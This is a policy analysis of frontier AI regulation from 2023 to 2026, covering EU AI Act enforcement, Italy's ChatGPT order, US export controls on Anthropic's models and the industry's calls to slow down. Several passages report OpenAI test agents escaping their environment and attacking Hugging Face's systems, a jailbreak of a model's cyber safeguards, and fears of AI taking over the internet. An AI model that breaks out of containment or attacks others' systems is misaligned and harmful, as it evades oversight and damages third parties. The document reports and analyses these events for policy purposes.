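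The postponement also gives companies more time to launch systems that avoid the high-risk rules, because those already on the market when the rules begin to apply are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly. AI Fairness Insurance could therefore launch its health insurance tool in November 2027 without meeting the requirements until it made such a change.

Donelan had told MPs that legislating takes about a year in Britain. The EU amended its Act in a little over eight months. This is weak evidence that binding rules can change quickly when governments want them to, because the amendments eased obligations that companies disliked, and adding new ones would meet more resistance.

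### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and the Commission has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside the companies.

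The new powers took effect shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Benifei, who had helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active. The Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set covered safety, including how providers protect their models and monitor them after release, and whether outsiders evaluate them. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary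 of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

A company must answer a request, and faces a fine if it supplies false or incomplete information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can then order the company to change or withdraw it.

Whether the Commission uses its strongest powers will depend partly on Washington. Soares reported that, after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to act before a major incident and to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The office has 36 people to evaluate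 those models, which leaves it little choice but to focus on a few companies.

### The EU and the slowdown calls of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several American labs called for a slowdown, and the Commission gave two rather different answers in three days. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took questions on Monday 14 September. According to *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, he was asked whether the EU wanted frontier development to go faster or slower, and replied that it favoured innovation that complied fully with the Act. He said companies had to prove that their services were safe, and left it to them to decide whether to stop developing models that were not. *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, adds that he did not know of any approach from Anthropic, whose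 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the first call.

Regnier's answer followed the logic of the Act, which regulates the safety of what companies offer in Europe but not how fast they improve it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that the EU had already made much of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025. This is true of evaluation and reporting, but the Act doesn't include the kind of antitrust waiver Amodei asked for or any means of limiting the pace of development.

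In her annual speech to the European Parliament, von der Leyen supported the labs' call and promised to invite them to discuss how the EU could help. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, as Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reported. She also wanted to work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating models, verification and AI security. This put her at odds with Trump, who had dismissed the alarm. However, she did not announce a limit on training or a plan to make access to the European market depend on one.

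Parliament's response was mixed, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), and sceptics noted that most leading developers were outside Europe. This is a sound objection to any limit on training. Verification is a more promising role for the EU, because the Commission can already demand documents from foreign companies that sell there, and a slowdown agreement would need someone with that kind of access.

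EU leaders discussed AI in depth for the first time at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. Beforehand, von der Leyen said they would consider the possibility of the technology escaping control, the Romanian site caleaeuropeana.ro reported in *Von der Leyen*. Geoffrey Hinton spoke to the leaders about safety and society, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, spoke about competitiveness. Afterwards, von der Leyen spoke of about €30 billion for seven very large AI computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

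Mensch and Jim Hagemann Snabe, then chairman of Siemens, had both signed the executives' protest against the draft Act in 2023. The Commission appointed Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI in June 2026. At the end of November, he recommended simplifying the rules and raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI*. Supporting a slowdown at the frontier while building capacity at home fits the EU's position well, because most of the companies that would have to slow down are American and Europe would have more time to catch up.

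## Government orders that took AI systems out of use

While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Italy took ChatGPT out of use under an existing law. Three years later, the US government did much the same to two of Anthropic's models. In 2023 Andrew Ng had argued that governments could pass laws to make companies shut down their servers, and could do it fairly quickly, but neither Italy nor the United States passed a new law to take these systems out of use.

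### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Press reports of the bug led the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to open an investigation. On 30 March, the day after the pause letter became news, the authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

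Stanzione relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. He signed the order alone under an emergency rule, and the authority's board ratified it on 8 April. In Garante privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), he gave four grounds:

- OpenAI had not told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
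- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false.
- OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but nobody checked, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

The bug was not one of the grounds, and neither was any danger from more powerful models.

The Italian Data Protection Authority's order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. Defying it could have led to a fine and, under Italian law, three months to two years in prison. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and told the authority it was ready to cooperate (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*).

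Some commentators immediately connected the order with the pause letter. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, published in the newspaper Il Foglio on 1 April, Scudiero (2023) remarked that nobody would have expected Elon Musk and Stanzione to think alike, and that Stanzione had in effect granted the request for a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute wanted labs to stop training stronger models but did not want existing products withdrawn. Italy's order was closer to the reverse, since it withdrew an existing product and left OpenAI free to train a stronger one.

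### What OpenAI changed

On 3 April OpenAI asked for a meeting with Garante privacy. It spoke to the authority's board by video two days later, then asked it to lift the order. On 11 April, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. ChatGPT could return once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarises OpenAI's answers.

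| What the authority required | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining how it trains on personal data and what rights people have | A privacy policy and help pages covering training |
| A way for people, including non-users, to object to the use of their data | A form that lets Europeans object or ask for deletion |
| A way to correct false statements about a person, or to erase the data if correction is impossible | Research on correction continues; people can send requests by email or use the same form |
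| A link to the notice that people see before they register | Links on the home, login and registration pages |
| A new legal basis for training on users' data, either consent or legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
| A way for users to keep their own data out of training | An opt-out form |
| An age check that excludes minors by the age they declare | A date of birth for new users; under-13s refused, and those aged 13 to 17 must confirm a parent's consent |

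OpenAI did not do everything the authority had listed. It could not yet correct what the model said about people, and its age check admitted teenagers who claimed to have permission. But the authority was satisfied enough to let the service resume. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that the authority acknowledged the new information and the new ways for people to exercise their rights. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, 29 days after the order (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*).

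All seven changes concerned the website, the legal paperwork or people's rights over their data. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model or delay the next one.

The other two conditions, an information campaign and a proper system of age verification, went less smoothly. OpenAI placed an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper and notices in two. On 18 May the authority objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it first, and in June it said the plans for further publicity were below expectations. In September OpenAI chose an outside firm, Yoti, to check ages, partly by estimating them from a selfie. The authority had reserved the right to act again, but OpenAI had much less reason to hurry because ChatGPT was available again.

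### The fine that didn't last

The investigation continued for another year and a half. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign (Garante privacy, 2024). It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 bug to the authority, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had not checked their ages, and had not properly run an earlier information campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", Newsday reported.

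A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority, even for conduct that affects people elsewhere in the EU. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before Stanzione's order, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date. The judge held that an authority must be competent when it takes its final decision, and that Italy should have passed the file to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

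Because OpenAI won on jurisdiction, the judge did not need to examine the rest of the appeal. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, so the judgment does not settle whether the company's training was lawful. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine was the only one that European privacy enforcement against generative AI had produced.

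The ruling did not overturn the 2023 order, because OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the campaign. The judge noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need. The Italian authority may therefore be able to suspend a chatbot quickly but not to punish the company that runs it.

### Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos only to selected companies and agencies because the model was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. The US government had not ordered this restriction. The recipients used Mythos to repair weaknesses in their own systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this scheme, called Project Glasswing.

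The model's abilities nevertheless pushed Washington to act. In May the White House had an executive order ready to set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, but President Trump postponed it because he worried it would get in the industry's way. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he did not want to threaten the country's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, asking companies to submit their models for safety testing up to 30 days before general release. After lobbying, that period was reportedly cut from 90 days.

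The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing through the order anyway, because he would have needed a new statute from Congress or an existing one, which the order did not cite.

### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to order Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 was the public version, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026) that Anthropic could not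 reliably sort its users by nationality.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon usable. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

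Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It understood that somebody had asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic conceded that no company could make a model impossible to trick, but argued that one narrow trick did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

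An outsider can't settle this without seeing the demonstration. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is the most useful claim, because a government worried about an ability should worry about every model that has it, yet officials reportedly had no plans to control the others. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, Anthropic was fighting this in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. But the government put pressure on OpenAI two weeks later, so a grudge against Anthropic doesn't fully explain its conduct.

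### Exporting a chatbot

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which control sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also require a licence immediately by writing to a single company, without the usual public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

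How well the rules fit an AI model depends on what the government thought Anthropic was exporting.

The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are the easiest case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign staff. Rozenshtein noted that these staff might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

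The government could instead have meant that the model's answers were the export. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks, so an answer explaining how to build one might count. Whether this justifies banning all foreigners from asking the model anything depends on how well Anthropic's filters work, which was the point in dispute. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that an answer the model has not yet written is only potentially available, and the department has said that potential access does not count as a release.

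Finally, the government may have treated use of the model as the export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of the law. Export rules had not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

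Gizmodo quoted an expert, Phillips-Robins, as saying that export law was "not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should ask Congress for a law on dangerous models. This seems right, though nobody tested it in court, because Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing.

### Lifting the controls, and GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic began working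 with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments in exchange for the US lifting export controls on Fable 5, The Next Web reported (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The law firm Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke the commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for such a change, and other companies could not tell from it what the government would expect of their models.

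Also on 26 June, OpenAI, which had received no export order, confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners vetted by the government. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

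### Licensing in practice

Rozenshtein argued that the Anthropic case raised the question of whether the United States should have a licensing system for frontier AI, which he considered a larger question than whether one company got its models back. He wrote that if Washington meant to switch models on and off as national security assets, Congress would have to set proper standards and a process. By October, Lawfare had published an article whose title called the result a new "de facto" licensing system.

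People with quite different politics had reached that conclusion earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours markets, argued that the voluntary testing order had turned out to be involuntary preapproval. The liberal Center for American Progress called the system "voluntary" in name only, and complained that the government had completed its framework in August without publishing it.

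The administration's answer was in the June order, which disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Sacks described the export controls as a last resort in one case. The argument has some merit, because a licensing system normally applies to everyone, and the government did not announce that all companies needed permission.

Even so, the critics' account of how the system worked that summer is the stronger one. The letter of 12 June imposed an export licence requirement on two models. It also gave other companies, which had seen a rival lose its best product on a Friday evening, a strong reason to agree when officials asked for a voluntary limit on a release. OpenAI agreed to one. The companies had most of the disadvantages of licensing without the published tests, deadlines and appeals that usually come with it. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called it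 an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Later commitments, including the White House accord of September 2026, were also formally voluntary.

Days before the letter, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if independent assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but complained that the government had used it without any such assessment or protection.

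### Comparing the two orders

| | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | United States and Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Privacy law, which expressly allows a ban on processing personal data | Probably export control law, stretched to cover the use of a model |
| Speed | Ten days from the bug to the order | Anthropic withdrew the models within hours of the letter |
| Reach | People in Italy | Foreign nationals anywhere; in practice, every customer |
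| Conditions for lifting | Nine published conditions, seven of them due before service returned | Security commitments that Anthropic negotiated with the department |
| From order to return | 29 days | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days for limited use of Mythos 5 |

A model that runs on one company's servers has very nearly a single point where it can be shut off, and the company's home government can reach that point most easily. The White House science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, had doubted in March 2023 that there was "a single plug" to pull. Italy's order applied only in Italy, while a letter from Washington cut off Europeans too. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and Chatham House reported that the EU lost it days later. Neither government could have cut off access to a model whose weights anyone can download.

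Italy followed a better procedure than the United States. OpenAI knew from the first day which rules it had allegedly broken, and within two weeks it had a list of required changes and a deadline, while Anthropic had to work out for itself what the government was worried about. The American order responded to a more serious danger, though, since a model that helps people attack computer systems is more alarming than a missing privacy notice. A government with a clear statute on dangerous models could have acted on a danger that serious and still followed a procedure like Italy's, but the United States had no such statute in June 2026.

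### Did either order amount to a moratorium?

Both orders come close to being a pause in the loosest sense, because each stopped a company from offering a finished model to certain people for a few weeks. But each applied to one company and let its rivals keep selling, which is the worst outcome for a lab in the two-lab example. The GPT-5.6 delay spread the burden slightly by affecting a second company.

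Wider use of the same power could have amounted to a moratorium on releases. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". No official proposed applying it that widely, and the controls on Anthropic ended within three weeks.

Neither order stopped training, although both had some bearing on it. The wording of the Italian order covered all processing of Italians' personal data, including for training. In theory OpenAI could not have trained on that data in April 2023, but Altman said that month that the company was not training GPT-5, and the conditions for lifting the order let training continue if people could object to the use of their data. The American order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's two best models. A longer ban could have slowed its development work considerably, but the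 order did not prevent the rest of the staff from training a successor.

Chatham House objected that restricting models just before release does not control or slow development at the frontier. An example followed within weeks. In July, two models broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series whose release the government had asked OpenAI to limit.

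## The 2026 call by AI company leaders to slow down, and Washington's answer

Washington regulated frontier AI lightly before 2025 and even less afterwards. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and companies were free to train above it. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, recounts that Trump also told his agencies to plan for American dominance in AI, and that their plan, produced six months later, called for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny. Congress passed no comprehensive law. When the heads of AI companies asked for help slowing down in September 2026, the government had little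 beyond voluntary testing and the export controls it had used against Anthropic in June.

### From disclosure to binding rules

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked governments to make AI companies disclose more. Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He had since decided that these laws were no longer enough, because Mythos was so good at breaking into software that it already threatened banks and infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow.

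Amodei now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft designs before airlines can use them. Models above a compute threshold would need outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposal, adds that developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risks, which California and New York do not require. These proposals dealt with testing and release, and he did not yet propose to slow development down.

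In July about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured test.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune). They thought society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to the policy analysts Fist and Khan.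 They pointed out that nobody had yet settled what "pacing" meant.

The warnings grew stronger in early September. OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* treats the resignation as the start of the chief executives' calls, though Amodei gave other reasons for his call.

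### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He distinguished this from a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

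He had two reasons. First, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors since about that summer, and he feared that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, although the attack on Hugging Face had done little damage, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not blame OpenAI alone, because milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

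The prediction is the weakest part of the essay. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that Amodei did not explain how he arrived at it, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test. The second objection is weaker, since nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the case for slowing down does not depend on whether the danger is 6 or 36 months away, as long as it will probably arrive before the means of controlling it.

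The first step is what Amodei calls embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as the testing group METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors inside some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Evaluators alone do not slow development, but labs have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it, as was the case in 2023.

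As the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In one possible version described by Holland & Knight, if a model could break into software on its own more often than an agreed rate, its developer would have to pass set alignment tests before developing or releasing it further. Companies could also limit compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult, and a footnote mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust laws, which bar competitors from colluding.

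The third step is an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, especially China's, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei expected some steps to be much harder than others and did not insist on taking them strictly in order.

### Why not in 2023?

Amodei had not supported the pause letter, and he still thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He had asked then what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at that point could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways researchers could observe and try to correct. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

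This is a good argument about laboratory research, and OpenAI made a similar one in April 2023. However, the Future of Life Institute had also wanted time to set up auditors, regulators, and a way to track large pools of computing power, none of which depended on having a model that could hack. In September 2026 Amodei was asking for outside evaluators inside the labs and a legal way for companies to coordinate, both of which governments could have started on three years earlier.

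Amodei's reasoning could also let labs keep postponing a slowdown, because if stronger models are always more useful to study, a lab can argue at any point for building one more first. He would presumably answer that current models, which he called "an almost endless gold mine", already provide more than enough material, but he did not say how much understanding would be enough.

### What the other companies endorsed

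Altman and Elon Musk, whose AI company was by then part of SpaceX, replied within hours. Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier", according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, and said pacing had been a major topic at the company for weeks. In an interview with Fortune, he said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. He supported the plan's first step and the general idea of slowing down, but did not say by how much.

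Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. This is much less than Amodei had asked for, since the two dangers in the essay, agents escaping from tests and AI building its own successors, arise inside a lab before any release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) defended something like Musk's version by comparing AI to drug development, in which laboratories keep making new compounds and regulators test them before sale. The comparison works for products that are dangerous only once people use them, but an AI agent could break into another company's computers while still being tested.

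Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed the right way forward and linked it to a body he had proposed in July to set standards for frontier AI across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing such a body, according to the Washington Post, as cited by the Greek news site Reporter in *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας*. The body's standards might or might not include a limit on speed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that he agreed.

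None of the company leaders who called for a slowdown gave a date for it. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay in response, or said whether slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between generations. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

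### The government declines

Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction on 10 September, two days before the essay. On 13 September reporters asked him about the companies' call at his golf resort in Ireland. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he said the United States was leading China and "whoever wins AI, wins". He said guardrails were possible but "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. He accepted a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

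Trump also called the warnings a hoax in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during a conference. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. Garekar reports that David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, saw the company leaders' call to slow down as an attempt at regulatory capture, with rules that would hobble newer rivals. That explanation fits badly with Trump's question, since the same rules could hardly both bankrupt the leading companies and entrench them.

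Sacks's main reply, on 13 September, was "go ahead". He wrote that he could not see what the labs saw, and that if their unreleased models frightened them he supported a decision to slow down, but they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought their motives were partly selfish, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability. A week later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave much the same answer on Fox News. The Chinese site ifeng, citing Business Insider in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), reported him as saying that a company that believed its technology was unsafe could stop without being forced to. He added that the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before.

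Sacks and Kratsios were right that each company sets its own timetable, and Anthropic could have delayed a model on the day Amodei published his essay. But Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together because a company that slows alone falls behind its rivals, as in the two-lab example. Permission to slow down doesn't solve that problem. Liability helps somewhat because it gives every lab a reason to be careful, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and the damage Amodei described could exceed that. It is also hard to see how the offer served the president's own aim. If the most cautious American companies slowed down and the others did not, the United States would lose some of its lead over China and gain little safety.

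Congress was no more willing to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing as Eric Schmidt and others had in 2023 that China would overtake the United States. He wanted companies to take the lead and warned against an emergency session to regulate AI. With the midterm elections less than seven weeks away, congressional leaders agreed that something should be done, but Garekar found that they had no firm plans and lacked the will to regulate. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared their request to a Trojan horse.

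On 19 September Trump repeated that he would do nothing to "stifle" AI, and announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control. So the administration accepted that such incidents needed a government response, but planned to deal with them after they happened.

### China's reply

Chinese officials were also hostile to the calls, describing them as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Observer reported that some people in China suspected American companies of coordinating to stop the country from catching up.

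The essay gave some grounds for that suspicion. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be dangerous for the world, and he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to join an agreement. A country in second place has less to gain from a joint slowdown than the leader, particularly if the leader means to keep it there. Still, the two governments found some agreement during a state visit that month, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Kratsios had also said that the two countries could usefully discuss how to avoid shared risks.

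The American argument about China assumes that Chinese labs would keep the same pace if American labs slowed down. ChinaTalk's December analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, questions that assumption. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs could not follow closely after American ones. Chinese labs learn from the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and read published American research. If US labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would have about six months less new material to learn from, so the real gap might hardly change.

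A limit on American compute would shrink the lead more, though by less than it first appears, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If each step takes four times as much, for example, a lab that gives up half its compute falls half a step behind, since two is the square root of four. ChinaTalk's article concludes that such limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates from one analysis, and they depend on how much of China's progress comes from following American labs. If they are roughly right, the United States could slow its own companies somewhat without first reaching an agreement with Beijing, and the argument that Trump and Johnson relied on is much weaker.

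### The antitrust question

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but some kinds, including agreements simply to limit output, are automatically illegal. Holland & Knight warns that a court could put an agreement by labs to slow their progress in that category, and then even a good safety argument would be unlikely to make it legal. An agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company still setting its own timetable, would look very different.

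Sacks's remark about permission was therefore true only of a company acting alone. Competitors might well need permission to act together, and the waiver request was an attempt to get it. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

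According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. The plaintiffs cite no leaked documents or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the conduct was legally risky, and Altman's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

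The suit has an obvious weakness, because none of the companies had announced a delay to any model or agreed on a limit. Publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from agreeing to restrict output. Lehane's statement probably helps the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed. Whether or not the plaintiffs win, the suit gives lawyers at every lab a reason to advise against the conversations Amodei wanted.

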